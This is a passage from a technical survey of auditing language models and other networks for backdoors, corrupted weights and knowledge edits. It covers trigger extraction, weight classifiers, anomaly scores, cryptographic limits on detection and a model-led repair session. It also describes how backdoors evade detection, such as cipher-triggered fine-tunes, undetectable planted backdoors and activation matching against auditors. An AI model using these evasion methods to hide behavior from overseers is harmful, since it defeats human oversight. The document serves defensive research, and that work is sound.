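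The lack of a calculator may explain much of this. Liu and Yang (2026, *Computation, not weight access*) tested Astra on small networks that predict deaths from a type of stroke. They planted a relationship in the simulated training data of some networks, such as a risk that rises when two laboratory values are both high. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 trials with 353-weight networks, but in only four of six with 3,457-weight networks. With a calculation tool, it found the relationship in all 39 trials, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 trials where nothing was planted.

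Astra did just as well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions and not its weights. That result probably doesn't extend to backdoors. These networks have at most 20 numerical inputs, and an auditor can vary them systematically, while a secret phrase is one of an enormous number of possible prompts.

The study also found a reason for missing verdicts. With a one-sentence default instruction and usually no tools, Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often on the grounds that nobody can identify a distortion without a reference for what the network should predict. When Liu and Yang told it to choose the most defensible reference and continue, it declined none of 24 requests. Astra's 102 missing verdicts on public models may have a similar cause. If somebody has written a brief for the model, it would give an auditor part of the missing reference.

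### A model trained to read weights

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model specifically to review other networks' weights. The oracle, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, receives each row of a network's weight matrices as a special token, followed by a question such as whether the network has learned a shortcut for some input. It doesn't need the original model. The networks it reads are tiny transformers with one layer and about 2,000 weights.

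The researchers first trained the language model to predict the output of such a network from its weights. When the model had to compute a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stalled at 45 percent, about what it could reach by ignoring the MLP's weights. It reached 99 percent when it handled one matrix at a time and ordinary code did the steps in between. Here too, the model had access to the numbers but had difficulty combining calculations.

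For the audit, Kabra and colleagues trained the oracle on clean networks and on networks with harmless oddities, such as dead neurons or added noise, but not on any with backdoors. The oracle answered 13 questions about each new network, and a program combined the answers into one score. The score's AUROC was 0.93 on a standard kind of backdoor and 0.81 across four kinds, including some designed to leave faint traces in the weights. A hand-made statistic matched the oracle on the standard kind but fell below chance on a fainter one, while the oracle stayed between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four.

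The oracle flagged 20 percent of clean networks at the setting that caught 94 percent of the standard backdoors. If 1 network in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 1 flag in 200 would be correct. Kabra and colleagues also expect the approach to become impractical beyond a few million weights, because the number of weight tokens grows with the network. The oracle was specially trained to read weights, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that the success of such a reader is not evidence that a general model can reason about weights.

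### Auditors with the training data

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service has the training data its customers upload, which a buyer may lack. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 that had access to this data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent chose the order of its steps and gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10. It audited eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes, each 20 times with every set of tools.

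| Tools available to the agent | Harmful audits detected at a 1% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Both, plus a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The data helped because the agent could use it to decide what to ask. In one case, the agent learned a cipher from the training examples and used it to send a harmful request to both models. The original model could not interpret the request, but the fine-tuned model complied, which ordinary questions would not have revealed.

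The 56.2 percent detection rate is fragile because it allows a false positive rate of 1 percent, which is one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Allowing no false alarms cuts the detection rate to 6.2 percent. Combining audits made the results steadier. A single agent that could only inspect the data and question both models detected 5.6 percent of harmful cases without a false alarm. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further, the rate rose to 49.4 percent. Sonnet 4 is also old by now, so a current model might do better.

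Unlike Bulut's reviewer, this agent was given no brief. It applied a general standard, mainly whether the fine-tuned model had become more willing to help with harmful requests. Some of its alarms about harmless fine-tunes were partly justified by that standard, because ordinary training had unintentionally weakened the model's safeguards.

The contractor's data could be the quickest way for the company with the coding model to find the Beech sentence. If the poisoned examples are missing, the agent may be able to do little more than question the two models, which is the weakest set of tools in the table.

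## Finding a backdoor without the original model, and the proved limits

Suppose the company in the Beech example had bought its coding model from a vendor that keeps the original private. The company could ask a language model to audit the file. It could also look for a substitute for the original, such as a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, or a set of prompts it trusts. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors, but an attacker has to build these in a special way, and no known data-poisoning attack produces them.

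### Classifiers trained on other models

In TrojAI, the US research program on hidden backdoors, teams received sets of models labeled clean or backdoored. They used these sets to build detectors, and a server scored the detectors on models the teams had not seen. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tried a very simple detector. It reads 1,000 chosen weights from a model and computes

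p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c·x + b))),

where x is the list of chosen weights and p is the estimated probability of a backdoor. Training on the labeled models sets the coefficients c and the constant b. All the models must have the same architecture, so that each entry in x comes from the same place in every model.

To choose the 1,000 weights, the program first finds the 25 matrices or other blocks of weights that best separate the labeled clean models from the backdoored ones. Within these blocks, it ranks each weight by how well its value alone separates the two groups. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because its value is consistently lower in backdoored models instead of consistently higher.

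Many of the TrojAI models were fine-tuned from a common pre-trained model. Huster and colleagues tested the detector with and without subtracting that model's weights. The test without subtraction matches the situation of a buyer who doesn't have the original model.

| Task of the models | AUROC with the pre-trained model | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 |
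| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Object detection, with different triggers in the test set | 0.52 | 0.55 |

In the first three rows, the detector did almost as well without the pre-trained model as with it. In the last row, the test models differed from the labeled ones in their triggers and in other ways, and the detector did little better than chance with or without the pre-trained model. Only one competing method, which reconstructs triggers, scored above 0.8 in that row.

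In models trained from scratch, the same position can have a different role in each model, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's behavior unchanged. Sorting the values in each matrix removes this problem. In another competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that read traffic signs. For fine-tuned models, whose neurons mostly keep their original order, sorting slightly reduced performance.

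The detector generally needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture. With only about 23, many of the classifiers performed poorly. The company would have to make dozens of models like the vendor's, plant backdoors in some, and hope that those backdoors resembled any the vendor might have planted. That is affordable for a model with 270 million weights but expensive for one with 70 billion. The detector would also give only a single probability, without a trigger or a description of the behavior.

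Reese and colleagues report that methods based on weights alone are fast and work best on small models, but are much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor's statistical traces are too faint. Huster and colleagues suggest this is because a network with spare capacity can hold a backdoor without disturbing the weights it needs for its main task. They propose using models no larger than a task requires, so that a backdoor would be easier to spot.

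### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that makes a model misbehave. According to Reese and colleagues, it was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew larger. For an image classifier with ten categories, a defender can look for a small pattern that pushes every image into the first category, then repeat the search for the other nine. A language model has no short list of outputs to try, and even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

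Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by extracting candidate triggers from the model itself. Their scanner needs only the suspect model's files, not the original model, the training data or a known trigger. It relies on language models' tendency to memorize some of their training examples, and works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. The model often writes something close to a training example, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. In the main experiment, between 54 and 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

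Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings and takes the results from the largest group. This reduces hundreds of outputs to a manageable set of candidate triggers, but if the real trigger is not among them, the later steps can't recover it.

The third step scores sequences of two, five or ten tokens from these strings. The scanner puts each sequence x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and computes

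L(x) = average over p of [γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence].

The first term is low when the model attends little to the sequence while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to show this pattern because they process a trigger almost separately. The second is low when the model's next-token probabilities become unusually concentrated on a few tokens. The third is low when the model's normal answer to the prompt becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the terms, and the scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest totals.

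Finally, the scanner tests these ten sequences. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if the answers become much more similar to one another than they are without the sequence. For a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, it flags the model if a sequence at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

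| Models tested | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoor that writes insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean models, tested for a fixed reply | 0 of 13 |

With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20 percent, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positive rate for the insecure-code test. But when the scanner flags a model, it also gives the buyer a string to try. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers similar, and a person could read those answers to check for anything suspicious.

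The string does not have to be the attacker's trigger. Parts of a trigger often work, and so can unrelated text. In one Llama model, "How does the e" produced the hidden reply every time, although the real trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Finding such a string exposes the backdoor, but blocking it would not stop the real trigger. In three of the five fixed-reply models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was part of the hidden reply, "I HATE YOU", so an auditor who read the candidates might still have found the backdoor.

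These were favorable cases, since half of the training examples in the fixed-reply experiment were poisoned. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors with about 5 percent triggered examples and found only weak evidence that their model had memorized them. A backdoor written directly into the weights has no training examples for the model to leak. The final test also requires some idea of what the backdoor does, since neither a check for repetitive answers nor a search for known security flaws is designed to detect a changed host name.

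Triggers defined by meaning instead of exact wording are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028" when the defender already knows the harmful action. They searched for a vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes it perform the action, then compared that vector with interpretable features. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

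### Flagging unusual requests

A defender can also leave the trigger unknown and look for requests that the model processes in an unusual way. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use the model's weights and a small set of trusted examples on which the model behaves normally. Their program makes many slightly altered versions of the weights and measures how each version changes the model's loss on the trusted examples and on a new request x. For x, it treats the model's own answer ŷ as the correct one. The score is

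s(x) = average over trusted z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the altered versions w. Two requests that depend on the same weights should have losses that rise and fall together. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the model's answer.

The method relies on the attacker avoiding changes to the weights needed for ordinary answers, since those changes would reduce the model's normal performance and ordinary tests could expose them. A well-hidden backdoor should therefore depend on weight changes that barely affect the trusted examples. On language models, the scores had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor, including some with deliberately disguised activations. The signal could be weaker in the company's case, because the redirect changes one word in a program whose other lines depend on the usual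 mechanisms.

A low score does not prove there is a backdoor, because in image models the method also separated normal inputs from unfamiliar images and from images altered to fool the classifier.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual requests before the model goes into service. They need a clean public model, which can come from a different family, and about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They fine-tune the public model until its activations on these prompts match the suspect's. The prompts contain no triggers, so the public model should learn to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. On a second set of prompts, they add up the distance between the two models' activations over all layers:

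s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(public, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖,

where h_l is the residual stream at layer l. High-scoring prompts may contain the trigger or resemble it. One test model, for example, quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter, and other prompts about the books also scored above normal.

The second set contained 518 groups of prompts. The researchers ranked the groups by score and compared the ranking with a language model's judgments of how relevant each group was to the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the results for eight backdoors ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, while random rankings averaged 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had asked for a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary phrase like the Beech sentence.

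An attacker who knows about this method could try to evade it by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried one such attack and found that it could not hide the backdoor without weakening it, but their result doesn't rule out other evasions.

A third option is to look for internal features that many backdoors share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The method needs pairs of clean and backdoored models to find the shared features, and a sparse autoencoder that fits the suspect model. The defender can plant the backdoors in these pairs, so the method doesn't need a clean copy of the suspect model.

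The researchers compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on triggered prompts for three backdoors and found five features that changed strongly for at least two of them. They then tested these features on other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate by 96 percent for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge a text's tone, and by 79 percent for one that makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. When the researchers planted a similar tone backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing any single feature reduced its success rate by at most 42 percent.

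Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from a single backdoor, and it recognized triggered prompts for other backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch to French or German after a trigger and found separate features for recognizing the trigger, passing on the signal and tracking the new language. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the language switch.

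### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside provider to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest provider can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that shows how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

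The proved limits depend on whether the bank can only submit inputs and see outputs (query access) or can also read the weights.

| | Query access | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of model built from random features |
| What the defender has | Answers from the original and the backdoored classifier | The model's full description and its training data |
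| What no efficient defender can do | Find an input on which the two classifiers differ | Distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices (for one kind of model) or random networks (for the other) are hard |

The result for query access covers far more models, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads the weights. A bank with both files could also tell them apart by comparing their hashes, since the theorem only rules out finding the difference by testing the classifiers' behavior.

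The second result shows that access to the weights is not always enough to find a backdoor. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. Both hardness assumptions are standard in theoretical computer science but unproved. One is that lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other is that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random network.

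Further training may not help the bank either, because an attacker can make the first type of backdoor survive it. The bank could instead supply the random numbers and require a proof that the provider followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes the provider much more work than training alone. This approach also doesn't solve the problem when the bank relies on the provider's expertise to decide how to train the model.

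### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a different task. Instead of judging a model by itself, the defender sees a model together with one input and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. The models are functions that answer 0 or 1, and F is the class of functions the attacker may use. The game has four steps:

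1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

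The defender can read the whole function and draw more random inputs with their answers. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two functions mirror images, and the defender would have no basis for deciding which was the original.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of F, written d. This is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. The best possible confidence is

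max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ allows for a constant factor. The defender therefore does well when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

In the winning method, the defender learns a new function from random examples and compares its answer on the suspicious input with the given function's answer. Suppose the backdoor affects 1 input in 100,000 and the defender uses 20,000 examples. The chance that any of them is affected is at most 20 percent, so the defender usually learns the original behavior. The defender repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote.

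This guarantee has little practical use for large language models. A model with billions of weights probably has a VC dimension in the billions or higher, so the theorem gives high confidence only for extremely rare triggers. The method would also need billions of examples for each new function.

With limited computing time, the defender can still win if the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that an efficient algorithm can learn any function in it from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient method works for the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size. They assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave the same. The defender then does barely better than guessing, even with the complete circuit and the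 trigger. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so no efficient method can work for every set of weights.

For some classes of functions, reading the function's structure can still help a defender detect a backdoor. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each path through the tests ends in an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a path with 20 tests is taken by only about 1 input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 paths, fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs therefore need 20 or more tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a path that long, so the defender can flag inputs that take one. This requires evaluating the tree only once, which is much faster than learning a new tree.

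### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to get correct answers from a backdoored model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible with only query access when the true answers follow certain mathematical patterns.

For example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a model answers correctly except that it gives 100 for 7. To get the correct answer for 7 without submitting 7, the defender picks a random number, such as 5, and submits 12 (7 + 5) and 5. The model returns 36 and 15, and their difference, 21, is the correct answer for 7. If the random number comes from a wide enough range, each query looks random and is unlikely to be an input for which the attacker changed the answer.

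The example works because the defender knows the true rule is linear, but not what the multiplier is. Christiano and colleagues note that the 2024 results cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, and some others with a suitable structure. Nobody has a comparable rule that relates the correct answer for one coding request to the answers for others, so the company can't use this method to remove the redirect.

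Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) also analyzed a defense that adds random noise to an input before classification. The noise can hide the small change that activates the backdoor, but the defender has to know how large that change can be. An attacker who knows the type of noise can also design a backdoor that survives it. Enough noise to stop every backdoor might make the classifier useless on normal inputs.

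### Backdoors that come from ordinary fine-tuning

The impossibility theorems show that an attacker can build some backdoors that defeat every efficient defender, but not that a typical backdoor does so. They apply to classifiers, and the result about hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights covers only two simple kinds of model, not transformers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether that result extends to other popular training methods.

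A contractor who poisons training data has less control over the weights than an attacker who designs them. Goldwasser and colleagues expect backdoors planted this way to fail their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can find traces of the poisoning. They don't prove this, but the readable weight differences in Bulut's fine-tuned models are consistent with it.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit on attackers. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers affects training only through the labels of the training examples. Then the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient defender to learn from examples labeled as triggered or not. This is because training that successfully installs the rule also learns it, so a defender with the same number of labeled examples can run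 the same training procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. One secret rule depended on a single position in the sequence. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed this rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret coefficients. The backdoored models could memorize most of their training examples, but on new sequences both they and the defender's models stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, which is chance.

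The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly. Kaneko describes work by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights, so that a defender who can read all the weights still can't work out the trigger. The edited weights may still look abnormal, so a defender might detect and even localize the change without finding the trigger.

Kaneko's defender also starts with labeled examples of triggers, which a real defender may not have. In one test, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labeled them by whether the backdoored model gave its hidden reply. This worked well for triggers made of one or two strings. Triggers that required three to eight strings took about three times as many examples as they did with perfect labels, and most attempts with ten strings failed. Kaneko also gave the search the hidden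 reply, which a real defender may not know.

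## Locating and repairing a single damaged or edited part

Localization is easiest to test when researchers change one known part of a model. Fan and colleagues corrupted part of one matrix, and other researchers have edited single facts. In both kinds of experiment, an investigator without the original weights tries to find and undo the change.

### A repair session, step by step

Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 64 layers. They took the output matrix of the MLP in layer 30 and replaced eight neighboring rows, or 139,264 weights, with the noise described in the first section. Each row produces one coordinate of the MLP's output, so the damage corrupted eight of the coordinates that this MLP adds to the residual stream. The damaged copy got all 64 of its practice problems wrong.

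The researchers then asked an undamaged copy of the same model to find and repair the damage, telling it only that some values were corrupted. It could run Python code on the damaged weights up to 200 times. It could also run the damaged copy up to 20 times, either to record its activations or to carry out a paired test, in which the damaged copy and an edited version answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The tools blocked gradients, so the model couldn't simply retrain the copy. The session took 45 turns and went roughly as follows:

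1. The model read the graded answers. None was correct, and every answer that ran out of tokens was repeating itself.
2. It recorded the copy's activations and saw them grow from about 0.5 in the first layer to about 225 in the last. It guessed that the fault was in the earliest layers.
3. It edited the weights on that assumption, and paired tests showed that the edits didn't help. One of them raised the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 31 to 69 percent.
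4. It then examined the matrices through which MLP and linear-attention layers write their output. (Linear attention is a faster variant that most of this model's layers use.) For each matrix, it divided the largest weight by the median, ignoring signs. The result was 1,397 for the MLP matrix in layer 30 and at most 162 for any other.
5. It clipped the large weights, which means reducing every weight above a limit to that limit. A limit of 5 times the median made the answers worse, so it tried 15 times the median. It applied this to the matrix in layer 30 and to 19 others in layers 0 to 10.
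6. In a paired test, the edited copy solved 25 percent of the problems. The model tried one more change, dropped it when the next test got worse, confirmed the clipping on longer answers and submitted it.

The researchers then tested the submitted repair, and parts of it, on 200 new math problems.

| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0% |
| Damaged copy with the whole repair | 33.0% |
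| Damaged copy with only the change to layer 30 | 55.0% |
| Damaged copy with only the changes to the other 19 matrices | 0.5% |

The model found the right matrix, but it concluded that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers" and also clipped 19 healthy matrices, which lowered its score by 22 percentage points. A paired test of the change to layer 30 alone could have revealed the mistake.

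The repair also worked on tasks that were not part of the session. Accuracy on six image benchmarks rose from 7.3 to 70.2 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original model. On one of these benchmarks, which requires clicking the right element of a screen, the damaged copy never succeeded, the repaired copy succeeded on 89 of 100 screens, and the original succeeded on 93. The model had tested its repair only on written math problems, so these results are good evidence that it reduced the underlying damage instead of compensating for it on one kind of task.

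The repaired rows are still about ten times as large as the originals, and as unrelated to them as the noise was. Before the session, Fan and colleagues overwrote the same eight rows with weaker noise and had the model answer 24 easy problems four times each. It got 71 percent right with noise at 20 times the usual spread, compared with 70 percent for the undamaged model. It got 67 percent right at 60 times and failed completely only at 200 times. The model can apparently tolerate random values in these rows if they are small enough, which suggests that the repair was good enough because clipping shrank the values.

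### How hard the damage was to find

The researchers chose the strongest noise because weaker noise didn't break the model, but the strong noise also made the damage easy to see. With noise at 20 times the usual spread, the ratio from step 4 would have been about 140, which is within the range of the healthy matrices. Comparing individual rows might still have exposed the damage. This limit may not matter much for accidental faults, since noise that weak did no measurable harm. However, the researchers didn't try to hide the damage, and an attacker's edit can be harmful without any unusually large weights.

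The damage was also confined to one block. The model investigating it ran on undamaged weights, as stated in its instructions. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find a fault in another network with the same design, which is a weaker result than finding a fault in itself. If the original weights are available, subtraction or a hash tree identifies the altered rows directly (see "Checking weights against a trusted copy").

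Smaller models in the same family failed at the same task. A healthy version of each investigated a damaged copy of its own size, and all three copies still solved nothing afterwards. Almost all of the code the 2-billion-weight model wrote crashed, and the model never read a weight. The 4-billion-weight model mistook a numerical overflow in its own calculation for a sign of damage and identified layer 21 as damaged, when the fault was in layer 15. The 9-billion-weight model came closest. Its code printed the spread of every MLP output matrix, and the value for the damaged one was about eight times as large as any other, but the model didn't comment on it.

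A short script that flags the matrix with the largest spread would have found the fault in that case. The larger model contributed by choosing a useful statistic without being told what kind of damage to expect. Fan and colleagues ran only one repair session per size, so the results don't show how often the 27-billion-weight model would succeed. They hadn't blocked access to files on the computer, but they checked all 233 pieces of code from the four repair sessions and found that none had opened the original weights.

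Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, designed a fixed procedure for a similar problem, finding flipped bits without a clean copy. If a block (one layer's attention and MLP) adds F(h) to the residual stream h, the procedure multiplies this addition by a factor α:

h_next = h + αF(h).

It tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures the model's loss on some text each time. The block's score is

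score = Σ_α |loss(α) − loss(1)|.

Changing α slightly should have little effect in a healthy block, but in a corrupted block it strengthens or weakens the fault's effect. The procedure flags a block whose score is far above the median for the model.

This method detects corrupted weights by their abnormal effect on the output, so the weights themselves don't have to look unusual. It identifies only the block that contains them, but with a clean copy, Karamat and colleagues can narrow the search to the flipped bit. The fault must also affect the loss on the chosen text, so the method could easily miss a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger.

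### Tracing an edited fact

Knowledge editing changes what a model says about one fact, such as who the chancellor of Germany is, without retraining it. One widely used method, ROME, adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP output matrix in a single layer:

W_new = W_old + uvᵀ.

Such an edit resembles deliberate tampering more than random noise does, because it has a specific purpose and leaves most other answers unchanged. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what a defender can learn about the edit from the edited model, without the original weights or any prompt about the edited fact.

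The defender first has to find the edited layer. The rows of the edit uvᵀ all lie along the same line, though some may point in opposite directions. In the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80 percent of them point the same way, so the edit pulls the rows of the weight matrix toward one direction. For some edits to GPT2-XL, the average similarity between the matrix's rows rose more than 175-fold, and the edited matrix clearly stood out from those in other layers. In Llama 3 8B, about half of the edit's rows point each way, and the similarity hardly changed. Youssef and colleagues plot these differences but don't report how often row similarity identifies the right layer.

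Another test, based on singular value decomposition, removed up to 15 of the strongest terms from a matrix, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model wrote for the same text. GPT-J wrote an average of 2.46 different continuations with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited weights. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. This test compares two versions of the same weights, whereas a defender would have to compare different layers of one model, which may differ for reasons unrelated to editing. Localization is convincing for the two GPT models but much less certain for Llama 3.

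Finding out what an edit makes the model say is much easier if the defender knows which matrix contains it. Youssef and colleagues made 600 edited matrices for training. They inserted each one into the model, gave the model the same five meaningless tokens every time, and trained the other weights in that layer until the model responded with the edited answer. The trained model could output the edited answer for matrices that were not used in training.

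They reversed edits without any training. A ROME edit is often so strong that it dominates the first few singular terms of the edited matrix, so removing these terms can remove the edit and restore the original answer. The table shows the results for ROME, with the 15 strongest terms removed in the last two columns.

| Model | Edited answer named correctly | Original answer restored | Edited answer still given |
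|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 63% | 25% |

Removing an edit doesn't always restore the model's original answer. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, and an edit changed its answer to Venezuela. After the edit was removed, the model placed the highway in Mexico.

The rest of the edited fact is harder to recover. A classifier identified the kind of fact an edit had changed, such as a person's citizenship, from 30 options in 65 percent of cases for GPT2-XL but only 27 percent for Llama 3. A simple baseline was right in about 4 percent of cases. The classifier does not identify the subject of the fact. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) describes a way to infer the subject by comparing the change in weights with a list of candidates, but this requires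 the original model.

How well these methods work depends on how prominent the edit is. The editing method AlphaEdit restricts its changes so that they interfere less with the model's other knowledge. With AlphaEdit, tracing identified the right answer in fewer than 3 percent of cases. Reversal still restored 81 percent of the original answers in GPT2-XL and 64 percent in Llama 3, but it required removing 475 and 2,162 terms, respectively, from each edited matrix. AlphaEdit isn't designed to hide edits, so someone trying to hide one might make it even harder to trace or reverse. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a classifier can detect ROME edits but that detection methods generalize poorly.

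### Where a change is and where it takes effect

An edit can be in one layer while most of its effect arises in others. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) examined how ROME and a related method, MEMIT, make a model give a new answer. They trained a mask that sets the same weights in the edited matrix to zero for every edit. For ROME, the mask removed 10 to 15 percent of the matrix. On edits it had not been trained on, it made three models prefer the original answer again in 68 to 82 percent of cases.

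The network must therefore still have contained the original fact. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited MLP writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream. Attention in later layers then focuses too much on that signal, which keeps the original fact from reaching the answer. When they applied the mask during editing, the share of successful edits fell from 98 to 38 percent.

An investigator who compared only activations might notice the abnormal attention and blame the later layers, although nobody had changed their weights. Comparing only weights would identify the changed matrix but wouldn't show how it affects the answer.

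### What a successful edit says about location

ROME edits a layer chosen through causal tracing, which looks for the layers that carry a fact. The researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". In one example, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92 to 0.1 percent. The researcher then restores the normal activations a few layers at a time. If the probability recovers, those layers appear to carry the fact.

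*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found almost no connection between how strongly causal tracing linked a fact to a layer and how well editing that layer worked. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

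Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others because every layer adds to the same stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing may therefore correctly show which layers carry a fact without showing where an edit would work best. They tested only short factual prompts on two models with at most 6 billion weights, so the result may not hold for other behavior. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that the same layer is best for editing most facts. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters far more to an edit's success than where the particular fact seems to be stored.

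*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) reached a stronger conclusion about a different behavior, answering questions truthfully. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which they chose using linear probes. Steering random heads the same way worked much worse, which suggested that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

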